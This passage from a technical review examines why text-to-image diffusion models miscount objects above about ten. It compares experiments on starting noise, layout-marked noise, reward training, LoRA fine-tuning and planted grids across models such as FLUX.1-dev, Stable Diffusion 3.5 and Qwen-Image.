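Training on the first 1,000 images cut the error by about 70%, and adding another 499,000 did not reduce it further. Exact accuracy stayed below 23% in every run, even on the training data. Most of the successes were with small numbers. After training on 5,000 images, FLUX.1-dev produced the correct number of rabbits 77.8% of the time for requests of one to nine, 19.0% for 10 to 19, and less than 4% for 20 or more.

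Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to the architecture of diffusion models, so more data or a larger model would not fix it. The low accuracy on the training data gives this some support, because a model that only lacked examples should at least do well on the ones it had. But the experiment is too narrow for such a general conclusion.

One problem is that training was short. Runs had at most 10,000 steps of 64 images each, and the main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 3,000 steps, when it had processed 192,000 images, less than 40% of the largest training set. The bottom row of the table shows the effect of more varied images, but hardly that of more training.

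The team also used essentially one training recipe, with small LoRA matrices. Changing it to concentrate training on the noisiest steps, in which the layout forms, raised FLUX.1-dev's exact accuracy from 20.0% to 25.0%. All three models also get the number word from CLIP and T5, so an imprecise encoding could limit them all in the same way. Training a whole model from scratch, as Jeong and colleagues did with small models of about 90 million weights, would test the architecture more directly.

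Low resolution is a less convincing explanation. At 512 × 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3.5 has only 1,024 image positions, or about 20 for each of 50 rabbits. But FLUX.1-dev later drew 30 to 50 rabbits correctly 75% of the time at this resolution, once it had help with the layout. Yue and Vance also found that running the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its native resolution did not fix its counts above ten.

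### Why a grid is easier

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the same models with the same recipe on pictures in which the objects fill a seven-by-seven grid, starting from the top left. Exact accuracy was much higher, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on all diffusion models.

| Model | Random places | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | 18.4 | 41.2 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 18.8 | 52.7 |
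| FLUX.1-dev | 20.0 | 35.5 |

With a grid, the model can determine what to draw at each position from the number word and the position's place in the grid, without information about the other positions. If the prompt asks for 23 rabbits, the 23rd position gets a rabbit and the 24th stays empty. This doesn't work when objects are placed at random. The higher accuracy for grids therefore fits the idea that the models have trouble coordinating distant parts of the picture.

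Yet about half or more of the grid pictures were still wrong, usually by an object or two. Poor coordination can't easily explain these errors. An imprecise encoding of the number word is a more plausible cause, since a model that can't reliably distinguish 23 from 24 can't reliably draw the right number of objects. Too little training is another plausible cause.

### Using the generator as a counter

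Zhao and colleagues also turned the task around and tested whether the models could recognize a number. The program takes a picture of rabbits, adds noise, and has the denoiser predict that noise with the prompt "A photo of $k$ rabbits" for every $k$ from 1 to 50. If the model knows what 23 rabbits look like, the prediction should be best when the prompt says 23. With $L_k(x)$ as the average prediction error for picture $x$, the answer is

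$$\hat k = \arg\min_k L_k(x)$$

Unmodified FLUX.1-dev found the right number for 2.5% of the pictures and the version fine-tuned on 5,000 images for 3.3%, hardly better than the 2% expected from guessing. The unmodified model's answers bunched around 14 for small groups and around 30 for large ones, so it could roughly distinguish small groups from large ones. Fine-tuning made the answers more precise below ten.

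To save time, the program first ranked all 50 numbers in a quick test, then compared the best 20 more carefully. For the fine-tuned model, those 20 included the right number 54.1% of the time, against 40% by chance. The team credits the second stage with improving the right number's average rank from about 20 to about 10. But if the second figure is a rank among only the 20 remaining candidates, a random order would average 10.5, and the second stage added almost nothing.

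This test probably underestimates how well the models can match number words to counts. The fine-tuned model drew the right number of rabbits in 20.0% of its pictures, about six times as often as it identified the right number. A likely reason is that a picture with moderate noise still shows where the rabbits are. The denoiser can then predict the noise well without using the number word, so a wrong number barely raises the error.

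### One noise array, 3,000 prompts

The main evidence about noise comes from a FLUX.1-dev model that the team had fine-tuned on 5,000 images. They generated 300,000 pictures by running each of 100 arrays of starting noise with 3,000 prompts, which combined the numbers from 1 to 50, 30 kinds of animal and two wordings.

For requests of 30 to 50 objects, most arrays tended to produce a particular number of objects, regardless of the number requested. One tended to give 23 and another 40. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues highlight, about half of the pictures from an array had close to its usual number. A model fine-tuned on 100,000 images tended to produce the same numbers from the same noise, so the tendency is not specific to one training run.

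The objects also stayed in similar places. The team sorted the pictures from one array by object count and calculated the typical positions for each count. When the count rose from 24 to 25, for example, the existing positions barely changed and a new one appeared. Zhao and colleagues summarize this as noise determining the layout and text activating locations.

The noise inevitably has some influence on the layout, because the prompt doesn't specify where the rabbits should go. But a model could in principle draw 30 rabbits from every noise array and vary only their arrangement.

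Despite the noise, the prompt generally still influences the count. Over requests for 1 to 50 objects, a model that ignored the number word would be off by at least 12.5 objects on average, but the fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev was off by only 4.3. For requests of 30 to 50, however, always drawing 40 would give an average error of 5.2, lower than the model's 7.6. It seems that the number word sets the rough size of the group and that the noise matters more when the request is large.

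Starting noise may also favour certain counts more strongly in this model than in ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues think fine-tuning increases the dependence on noise because this dependence is easier to learn than a mapping from words to counts. Yue and Vance later found that in models without such fine-tuning, fixed noise keeps the layout but not a large count.

### Writing the layout into the noise

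If the model takes its layout from the noise, a program can write a suitable layout into the noise before sampling starts. Zhao and colleagues assign a box to each requested object and mark the boxes in one of three ways. The "scaled" method multiplies the noise inside each box by a constant, 0.1 in the main test, which leaves patches of unusually weak noise. The "fixed" method fills every box with the same stored noise sample. The "Gaussian" method keeps the original noise $\epsilon$ and adds a smooth hill for each of the $N$ boxes:

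$$z(p) = \epsilon(p) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w\,\exp\left[-\tfrac12\,(p-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma_j^{-1}(p-\mu_j)\right], \qquad \Sigma_j = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_j^2 & 0\\ 0 & \sigma_j^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $p$ is a position in the latent, $\mu_j$ is the centre of box $j$, and $\sigma_j$ is the width of the hill, which the team set to 0.8 times the size of the box. Each hill adds its height, $w = 0.3$, at its centre and 0.18 at a distance of $\sigma_j$. Ordinary noise values have a standard deviation of 1, so the change is too small to detect in any single value. But the average of 100 independent noise values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a denoiser that processes a whole patch can detect the shift.

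The team fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 GrayCount250 images with each kind of marked noise. The table gives exact accuracy in per cent.

| Noise | 1–9 | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| Gaussian | 86.7 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 39.2 |
| Fixed | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Scaled | 87.8 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 85.3 |

The Gaussian method did worst with large numbers of objects, perhaps because its wide peaks overlap when the boxes are close together. The other two methods leave sharper edges.

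These gains are very large, but they don't show that the model has learned to count, because an ordinary program reads "37" and places 37 boxes, and the model only has to draw a rabbit in each one. So the 85.3% measures how well the model follows a layout, while the 20.0% measures how well it follows a number word. It would be fairer to compare the method with GLIGEN or another model trained to follow boxes.

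The experiment supports the claim about noise less strongly than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They trained the model to use the marks, so the fact that it follows them doesn't prove that ordinary noise has a similar influence on the count. The experiment does show that a visible layout is much easier to learn than a number, since the model learned to follow the marks from 5,000 images but did not learn to follow the number word from 500,000.

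The model can follow only a limited number of marks. When the team extended training to 100 objects, the scaled method was right 95% of the time for requests of 30 to 39 objects, 38% for 50 to 59, and about 12% for 90 or more. The low resolution may begin to matter at that density. Ordinary noise gave almost no correct pictures above 60 objects.

### Natural scenes and picture quality

Most users don't want grey backgrounds, so the team built a second collection, NaturalCount6. It has 17,509 generated training pictures of two to six objects in ordinary scenes, such as five wallets on a shop's display table. SDXL made most of them, with other models as backups, and the team kept only those in which CountGD found the right number of objects. The test used eight kinds of object that were not in the training set.

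FLUX.1-dev produced the right count 72.5% of the time without fine-tuning and 74.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. With marked noise, accuracy rose to 85.0% for the scaled method and 86.3% for the Gaussian method. These results make it less likely that the method depends on line drawings, but they cover only small numbers, where the model was already fairly good. For six objects, accuracy was 60.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 65.0% with the Gaussian method and 72.7% with the scaled method.

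Stronger marks generally give more accurate counts but worse pictures. Zhao and colleagues found that the scaled and fixed methods made objects look less natural. The Gaussian method did no visible harm, but it did not have the best counts on GrayCount250. When people compared 500 pairs of GrayCount250-style pictures, they preferred the Gaussian version in 30.0% of pairs and the version from ordinary noise in 23.3%, and called the rest a tie.

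### Adjusting the noise without training

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models*, also change the starting noise, but they don't change the model's weights. They extend Zhao and colleagues' explanation, arguing that the noise favours a layout and that cross-attention in the early steps passes that layout on to the rest of the process. They therefore correct both the noise and the early cross-attention.

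Yue and Vance describe the procedure from the released code for SDXL, which works as follows:

1. SDXL generates a picture, and Grounding DINO counts the objects. If the count is right, the program keeps the picture.
2. Otherwise, the program averages the noun's cross-attention map over the first 20 of 50 steps and divides the areas of high attention into as many clusters as the prompt requests objects.
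3. It rearranges the starting noise around these clusters.
4. SDXL generates the picture again. During the first 20 steps, a loss on the cross-attention map keeps the layout close to the clusters.

Because the clusters come from SDXL's own attention, the new layout should conflict less with the noise than the planned layouts that Dahary and colleagues criticized.

Gu and colleagues report more accurate counts and better pictures than earlier methods, for prompts with one kind of object and with several. Yue and Vance reran the method on 64 everyday kinds of object, chosen by name alone. When they requested four or eight objects, the share of pictures with exactly the right number rose from 16% to 42%, as counted by the detector SAM 3. The figures were almost the same with Grounding DINO, but with OWLv2 the gain was smaller, from 13% to 26%. The median time was 117 seconds per picture.

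For requests of 12 to 30 objects, accuracy by SAM 3's count rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%. People counted the objects in the pictures for 16 of the kinds and found the right number in 11% of the corrected pictures and none of the originals. The method came close for requests of 12 and 16, with medians of 11 and 15 objects, but the medians for 20, 25 and 30 were only 7.5, 5 and 7. The program always found enough clusters in the attention map, so the new layout had the requested number of regions, but SDXL failed to turn many of them into separate objects.

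The rerun doesn't separate the effect of the rearranged noise from that of the attention loss. CountCluster, which only guides attention, also improved SDXL a great deal. Its tests used different prompts and counters, so this doesn't prove that CountCluster is better, but it leaves open how much the rearranged noise contributes. Running the method once with only the rearranged noise and once with only the attention loss would measure each effect separately.

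## What number words do past ten

Zhao and colleagues found that their fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev tends to draw the same number of objects from a given noise array, whatever large number is in the prompt. If ordinary models did the same, a word like "twenty" would have almost no effect on the count. Yue and Vance tested this in five open models without such fine-tuning: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image.

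Their prompts had the form "a photo of twelve cribs" and named one of 64 everyday kinds of object. They picked the kinds from a list of names without looking at any pictures, so the set includes awkward ones such as coils, veils and spice racks. They then varied only one thing at a time, such as the number, its spelling or the seed.

Because detectors miss many objects in crowded pictures, paid workers who never saw the request counted 3,088 of the pictures by clicking on each object. Two people counted each picture, and if they disagreed, a third person counted it and the median became the final count. The first two counts matched for only 50% to 82% of the pictures, depending on the study. The final counts were more consistent, differing by about 13% on average when new people recounted 48 crowded pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

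For each model, people counted only 16 of the 64 kinds of object. Comparisons between models are based on those 16 kinds, while most tests within Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium use SAM 3's counts for all 64.

### Why exact accuracy is not enough

Suppose two models draw from the same starting noise for four different requests. These numbers are invented:

| Requested count | Model A draws | Model B draws |
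|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 25 | 21 | 11 |

Both have an exact accuracy of 0%, but model A clearly responds to the number and model B doesn't seem to.

Measuring the size of the error doesn't solve the problem, because a model that ignores the requested number can easily do better than one that follows it loosely. A model that always draws sixteen objects is off by 33%, 0%, 20%, 36% and 47% of the requested count for requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30, an average of 27%. The NumBench score of Wadhwa and colleagues has the same weakness.

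Yue and Vance therefore use a measure they call same-noise order. Let $n(c)$ be the number of objects drawn from a certain starting noise when the prompt requests $c$. For pairs of requests with $c < c'$,

$$\text{order} = \Pr\big[\,n(c') > n(c)\;\big|\;n(c') \neq n(c)\,\big]$$

Order is the share of pairs, leaving out ties, in which the larger request gives more objects. The four requests in the example form six pairs. Model A draws more objects for the larger request in all six, so its order is 1. For model B, the count rises in two pairs, falls in three and stays the same in one, so its order is 2/5 = 0.4. A model that ignores the number should score about 0.5. Since both pictures in a pair share the noise and the kind of object, it doesn't matter if a model always draws some objects, such as wardrobes, too large to fit many in a picture.

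To judge how high the order should be, they simulated a loose estimator, which draws

$$n = \text{round}\left(c\,e^{sz}\right)$$

where $z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve and $s$ sets the scatter. They used values of $s$ from 0.30 to 0.45. At 0.30, about two thirds of the counts for a request of twenty fall between 15 and 27, and at 0.45 between 13 and 31. They also added the kinds of mistake that people make when counting generated pictures, so that the comparison with real models would be fair. The estimator is exact only 5% to 7% of the time for requests of 12 to 30, but its order for requests of 12 to 25 is 0.72 to 0.80. Its average relative error is 38% with the larger scatter, worse than that of the model that always draws sixteen, and 25% with the smaller one.

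A range of requests is within a model's reach if the model orders that range at least as well as the estimator with a scatter of 0.45. This threshold is a choice, and a stricter one would shorten the reach.

### How far each model follows the number

The table gives the results by people's counts. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Model | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Exact accuracy, 12–30 (%) |
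|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 [0.30, 0.64] | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 [0.43, 0.69] | 4 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 [0.53, 0.78] | 3 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 [0.62, 0.84] | 13 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 [0.65, 0.90] | 21 |
| Loose estimator | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | 5–7 |

All five models follow small numbers. Above ten, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following them, while FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still do so loosely up to 25. SDXL is in between. The median number of objects shows the same split:

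| Requested count | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| SDXL | 14 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 12 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 9 |
| Qwen-Image | 12 | 12 | 15.5 | 16 | 15 |

The medians also show a limit of same-noise order, which counts any increase in the right direction, however small. Qwen-Image has the highest order, so it usually draws more objects when the prompt requests more, but its median rises only from 12 to 16 when the request goes from 12 to 25. FLUX.2 [klein] has a slightly lower order, but its median grows at closer to the right rate, at least up to 20.

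Qwen-Image's exact accuracy falls quickly above twelve:

| Requested count | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy (%) | 100 | 94 | 94 | 50 | 63 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 16 pictures, so the rise from eight to twelve is a difference of two pictures. Grids seem to help. About a third of Qwen-Image's pictures for 12 to 30 objects showed a complete grid, and people counted the requested number of objects in 37% of these, compared with 13% of the others.

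In five of the seven tests that included both numbers, the median object count was lower for requests for thirty than for requests for 25, and for FLUX.2 [klein] it fell by more than half. Part of the drop may come from the word "thirty" itself rather than the size of the number. When Yue and Vance tried nearby numbers with FLUX.2 [klein], two of the three detectors found fewer objects for "thirty" than the average for "twenty-seven" and "thirty-five", but the difference could have been due to chance.

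Yue and Vance acknowledge that, with 16 kinds of object, most rankings between models also remain unresolved. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image ordered large requests better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on the same kinds of object, but the data don't distinguish SDXL from either pair. FLUX.2 [klein]'s order corresponds to a scatter of 0.42, just inside the limit of 0.45, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.89, so its reach could easily end before 25.

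A model's reach also depends on the choice of objects. On a different set, screened for objects that SAM 3 could recognize, SDXL's order for 12 to 25 was 0.78, and its median grew from 13.5 for twelve objects to 43.5 for thirty.

The tests covered only one sentence pattern, one kind of object per prompt and, with few exceptions, requests for up to thirty objects. Three models ran below their native resolution, including Qwen-Image, which also ran in a compressed 4-bit version. The method requires control over the starting noise, so it can't be used on closed systems that don't expose the seed.

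### Same layout, different count

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stops following the requested number soon after ten, but the number may still affect how many objects appear. Yue and Vance compared the effect of changing the number with the effect of changes that shouldn't matter to the count, such as writing "12" for "twelve" or "photograph" for "photo". They measured the average absolute change in $\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of objects. Going from 8 objects to 14, for example, is a change of $\log(15/9) = 0.51$.

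The last column of the table measures how much of the layout the change preserves for large requests. It is the correlation between 24 × 24 greyscale versions of the two pictures, where 1 means identical.

| What changes | Change in count, requests of 2, 4 and 8 | Change in count, requests of 12, 20 and 30 | Layout kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Seed | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
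| Spelling ("12" for "twelve") | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| "Photograph" for "photo" | 0.18 | 0.42 | – |
| Fine part of the noise | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The requested number has by far the largest effect on how many objects appear when a prompt asks for only a few. When it asks for many, changing the number affects the count about as much as changing the seed or the spelling, and not much more than the word "photograph" does.

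It also has no consistent direction. Across nine requested numbers from 12 to 30 and two seeds, the order was 0.50 (interval 0.45 to 0.55). This interval is much narrower than those in the comparison of models because it uses all 64 kinds of object and many more pairs. The objects were counted with SAM 3, which lowers the order somewhat even for an estimator that follows the number, but probably not to 0.50. People's counts for three of the requested numbers and 16 kinds of object gave an order of 0.52.

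### Redrawing only the fine noise

A new seed changes everything in the picture, so Yue and Vance also looked for a change that keeps the layout. Any array of noise is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ as the transforms of the noise from two seeds and $r$ as the number of cycles a wave completes across the picture, they built

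$$z_f = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[r \le f]\,F_1 + \mathbf{1}[r > f]\,F_2\,\big]$$

The redraw keeps the first seed's waves up to $f$ cycles and takes all finer ones from the second seed. The result is still ordinary random noise, unlike noise with boxes written into it. At $f = 8$, the redraw keeps structure coarser than about an eighth of the picture's width. The pictures had 768 pixels per side, so each channel of the latent had 96 × 96 = 9,216 cells and the same number of wave components. Only about 200 of these components have eight cycles or fewer, so the redraw replaces 98% of the noise's variance.

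Although so little of the noise remained, the layout changed about as little as it did when only the number changed. But the count in large crowds changed about two thirds as much as it did with a new number (0.33 against 0.51). Even redrawing only the waves above 16 cycles changed the count 0.71 times as much, in a test on 16 kinds of object.

When people counted the objects, the ratio for $f = 8$ was 0.69, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.20, so the fine noise may matter less than the number or just as much. Its effect was two and a half times as large as the difference between two counts of the same picture, so counting error alone doesn't explain it.

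The number of objects depends partly on noise finer than the objects themselves, which in these crowds were typically about a quarter of the picture's width. This is unexpected because the number seems to be part of the layout. According to *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), coarse structure usually determines a picture's layout and general meaning, and fine structure determines texture and sharp edges. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) found that coarse structure settles early in sampling and fine detail only at the end. Perhaps small differences determine whether two neighbouring objects merge or a narrow gap opens between them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

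Yue and Vance also tracked when the layout and the count settle. At each of the 40 steps, they computed the model's current estimate of the finished picture. In the typical run, the coarse layout was nearly final by step 2. By step 9, SAM 3's count was close to its final value in only 47% of runs for four objects and 28% of runs for 25. The estimates are blurry at this stage, so the count may settle somewhat earlier than SAM 3 can detect.

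Fine noise also affects the count in small groups. Above ten, however, a larger requested number no longer reliably produces more objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and changing the number moves the count not much more than redrawing the noise does. The results for FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image were similar. In these models, redrawing the noise moved the count about half as far as changing the number did for requests they still followed well, and about four fifths as far for requests of 20 or more.

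### Does the noise fix the count?

The results support half of the claim by Zhao and colleagues. The starting noise largely fixes the composition of the picture, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it doesn't fix the number of objects. Changing "twelve" to "thirty" in the prompt changes the count even when the noise stays the same.

For requests of 12 to 30 objects, the noise array has only a weak effect on how many appear. In SAM 3's counts, the kind of object, such as desks or jewels, accounts for 66% of the variation, the noise array for 8% and the requested number for 0.2%. Most of the remaining variation follows no regular pattern.

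The unmodified FLUX.1-dev doesn't always produce the same count from a given noise array either. In counts made by people, switching between "twelve" and "twenty-five" changed the number of objects 1.64 times as much as a new seed did, but not reliably in either direction. This is consistent with both what Zhao and colleagues found in their own fine-tuned version and their suspicion that fine-tuning makes the model more dependent on the noise. But it means their result shouldn't be extended to diffusion models in general.

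### Following the number through the model

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, information about large numbers seems to reach the denoiser early enough to matter. The pooled CLIP vector encodes the order of large numbers nearly as reliably as that of small ones.

To find out when the number affects the count, Yue and Vance changed it for only five of the 40 steps. For example, the prompt asked for twelve objects except during those five steps, when it asked for 25. "Two" and "four" moved the count toward the number they name only in the first ten steps. "Twelve" and "twenty-five" also affected the count early, and changing them in the first five steps altered 64% of the counts. But only 46% of those changes were in the right direction, and respelling the number as digits altered almost as many counts (59%). In FLUX.2 [klein], by contrast, the large number did move the count in the right direction,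 as measured by SAM 3, and the first 12 of 50 steps produced the whole effect.

The denoiser's predictions also suggest that the model treats a large number mainly as a different word and hardly as a larger quantity. Replacing "two" with "four" changed the early predictions 2.8 times as much as replacing it with "2", but replacing "twelve" with "twenty-five" changed them only 1.3 times as much as replacing it with "12".

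However, it doesn't completely ignore the quantity. In a test similar to Zhao and colleagues', which used a generator as a counter, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could partly tell its own pictures of 12 objects from those of 25. At the noise levels where the layout forms, it ranked a pair correctly with a probability of 0.68 to 0.83, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 for two and four objects. Most of the large groups in this test were neat grids, which may be easier to tell apart than ordinary groups.

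### Attempts to give the number a direction

Yue and Vance then tried to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium follow large numbers. The table shows same-noise order, based on SAM 3's counts, before and after some of their attempts. The amplification results compare 2 objects with 4, and 12 with 25. The other results cover the ranges 2–8 and 12–30.

| Attempt | Small requests | Large requests |
|---|---|---|
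| Amplifying the number | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Flow-GRPO (reward training) | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.49 → 0.38 |
| DiffusionNFT (reward training) | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.49 → 0.32 |
| LoRA, correct counts | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.46 → 0.58 |
| LoRA, shuffled counts | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.46 → 0.44 |

The amplification resembles ATHENA's steering, which can't improve the count if the model's own response to the number has no useful direction. People counted the right number of objects in 4% of the amplified pictures, the same as without amplification.

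They also tried to increase the count by taking the difference between the predictions for "four" and "two" and adding it to a request for twelve. This should have worked if the difference represented "more", but the median fell from eight objects to four. The difference seems to point toward a group of about four, so the model hasn't learned a general direction for "more" that applies to larger groups.

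Lack of room doesn't explain the failure. Adding "seen from far away" to the prompt roughly halved the area of each object, but the number of objects still didn't increase with the number requested. Adding "tiny" raised the order from 0.46 to 0.65, but when Grounding DINO was used to count the objects, the improvement was much smaller and could be due to chance.

Two of the attempts used existing versions of the model that other teams had trained with rewards. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) used GenEval's tasks, which ask for at most four objects, and trained at 512 × 512 pixels. The training made the model better at small numbers but not at large ones. Yue and Vance tested at the same size, so an unfamiliar resolution doesn't explain this result. Zhao and colleagues found an even lower limit when people counted the objects in the Flow-GRPO model's pictures. The model produced the right number for 95%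 of requests for four objects, 44% for five and 2.5% for seven.

One likely reason is that reward training mostly makes existing successes more frequent. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found that reward training raised the success rate on GenEval's counting prompts from 55% to 94%, but that the original model did as well when it had eight tries per prompt. The original model rarely succeeds with crowds, so training has few successes to make more frequent, and the GenEval reward didn't cover crowds.

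The LoRA experiment trained the model on 1,653 of its own pictures of 12 to 30 objects with correct counts, plus 384 pictures of two to four objects. A second LoRA learned from the same pictures, but with the number words shuffled among the pictures of 12 to 30 objects. This control shows whether any improvement comes from learning the numbers or just from practice at drawing many objects.

The LoRA trained with correct numbers raised exact accuracy, as judged by human counts, from 38% to 81% for four objects and from 13% to 38% for twelve. But its median count was twelve for every request from 12 to 25, and twelve was also the most common crowd size in the training pictures. Its ordering score for large requests was 0.43, no better than chance. Human counts did not confirm the small gain over the shuffled version that SAM 3's counts had suggested.

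The shuffled LoRA drew a median of 33 to 36 objects for every requested number from 12 to 25. So the model can draw many objects, but it doesn't link the number requested to how many it draws.

Training may still be able to create this link. The LoRA was trained for only 1,500 steps, with two pictures per step, and Yue and Vance stress that it is only one recipe. The fine-tuned models of Zhao and colleagues, which trained for much longer on simple drawings, learned to follow large numbers roughly.

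### Showing the count as a grid

If the model can draw crowds but can't work out their size from the prompt, one can show it the crowd instead. Yue and Vance cut one object out of a picture that the model had drawn for a small request and pasted copies of it into a grid with the requested number. They encoded the grid as a latent $x_{\text{grid}}$ and mixed it with noise:

$$z = (1-\sigma)\,x_{\text{grid}} + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma = 0.909$$

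The grid has a weight of only 9% in this mixture. The unmodified model then ran the last 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt.

People counted the objects in pictures meant to contain 12, 16, 20, 25 or 30. For comparison, the layout models GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, the latter built on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, received the same grid as boxes. A picture counts in the last column only if people also judged that its objects clearly looked like the requested kind.

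| Method | Exact accuracy (%) | Exact and clearly the right object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, prompt only | 4 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, planted grid | 59 | 53 |
| GLIGEN, boxes | 46 | 18 |
| InstanceAssemble, boxes | 68 | 38 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], prompt only | 13 | 8 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], planted grid | 93 | 68 |

The improvement over the prompt is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 80 pictures per method. The ranking of the planted grid and the two layout models is less certain, since the interval for the 59% runs from 40% to 76%. GLIGEN often filled the boxes with the wrong objects, such as little houses instead of cribs.

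The five numbers in this test also suit the method, because they all form grids without gaps. With 14, 19, 22 and 27 objects, where the last row is incomplete, the planted grid produced the right number of objects 39% of the time, compared with 63% for InstanceAssemble.

Describing the grid in words hardly helped. Given the prompt "twelve Xs arranged in three rows of four", or the equivalent for another number, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced the right number of objects in 7% of pictures, as counted by SAM 3. Accuracy was 24% when the model started from a grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour, 35% from a grid of some other object, and 52% from a grid of the object itself. A grid that more closely resembles the final picture leaves less for the model to determine.

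Another test used grids and prompts with different numbers, such as a grid of twenty objects and a prompt asking for twelve. The three models tested drew the prompt's number in only 0.7% to 3.5% of the pictures. The test puts the prompt at some disadvantage, because sampling from the grid begins when the steps in which number words have an effect are nearly over. The kind of object was easier to change. When the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of the pictures.

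An ordinary program does the counting here, as with the marked noise of Zhao and colleagues, and the model only has to preserve what it receives. Yue and Vance use the grid as a probe and don't recommend it as a method. The grid lowers the picture's score on PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, and it often fails for objects that suggest a whole scene. For example, a grid of spice racks can turn into one large set of shelves.

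## Learning to count from training data and rewards

Stable Diffusion 3 is less accurate with large numbers, which are also rarer in the kind of data it was trained on. To compare accuracy with frequency, Jeong and colleagues searched for number words from one to ten in the captions of LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images that most diffusion models have trained on. They used a language model to discard captions in which the number doesn't count physical things, such as "iPhone 5" or a price. They also ran 830 prompts for each number through Stable Diffusion 3 and used a detector to count the objects in the images. The model tended to be more accurate for numbers that appear more often in captions.

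This correlation is hard to interpret because ten dogs would probably be harder to draw than two even if captions mentioned both equally often. Separating the effects of caption frequency and object count requires controlling the training data.

### Ten spheres, from scratch

Jeong and colleagues built MOSAIC, a program that renders simple 3D scenes. Its counting pictures show one to ten identical spheres from above, without overlap. It also renders pictures for two comparison tasks. In the colour task, each picture has a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. In the spatial task, a second sphere lies at one of ten angles around a brown one.

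They trained small diffusion models of about 90 million weights on 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 of these pictures, at 128 × 128 pixels. Some models used a U-Net and others a transformer like that of Stable Diffusion 3. In the main experiments, the models received the count not as a word but as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the position for that count and 0 everywhere else. An imprecise text encoder therefore can't explain any failure. Compression can't either, since a classifier still counted the spheres correctly in 99.97% of pictures after the program had compressed and decoded them.

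The colour and spatial tasks were easy, with over 90% accuracy at every dataset size. Counting was different:

- With 2,000 pictures, accuracy was almost perfect, but the models were copying. Nearly all their pictures were close matches to a particular training picture, which of course had the right number of spheres.
- With 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, accuracy dropped sharply. There were too many pictures to memorize and too few to learn a general rule from. At 10,000, the best version of the U-Net always drew one sphere correctly but drew ten correctly only 44% of the time.
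- With 100,000 pictures, accuracy recovered, reaching 96.2% for the U-Net, and the models were no longer copying.

So a diffusion model can learn to draw up to ten objects from examples alone. Changing the model's size didn't prevent the dip in the middle, but the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) mattered a lot. With 100,000 pictures, a rate ten times higher reduced the 90-million-weight model's best accuracy to 48.6%, while a 40-million-weight model reached 98.8% at that same rate. The team chose the original rate using the largest dataset, so a rate chosen for 10,000 pictures might have made the dip smaller.

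### Rare numbers or crowded scenes?

To test the effect of rare object counts, the team also trained on skewed datasets modelled on LAION-2B. In the largest, 22,550 pictures had one sphere and only 3,000 had ten. Skew made the dip worse, but with 100,000 pictures the models recovered with or without it.

The number of pictures of ten spheres does not seem to determine by itself whether counting succeeds. Counting failed on the balanced set of 50,000 pictures, which has 5,000 of ten spheres, but recovered on the skewed set of 100,000, which has fewer. Pictures of every count probably help the models learn something about keeping spheres apart.

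The skew was mild, though, with the most common count only 7.5 times as frequent as the rarest. In LAION-400M, Paiss and colleagues found over 1,500 times as many correct captions for "two" as for "ten". MOSAIC doesn't show that an imbalance as large as LAION-400M's is harmless.

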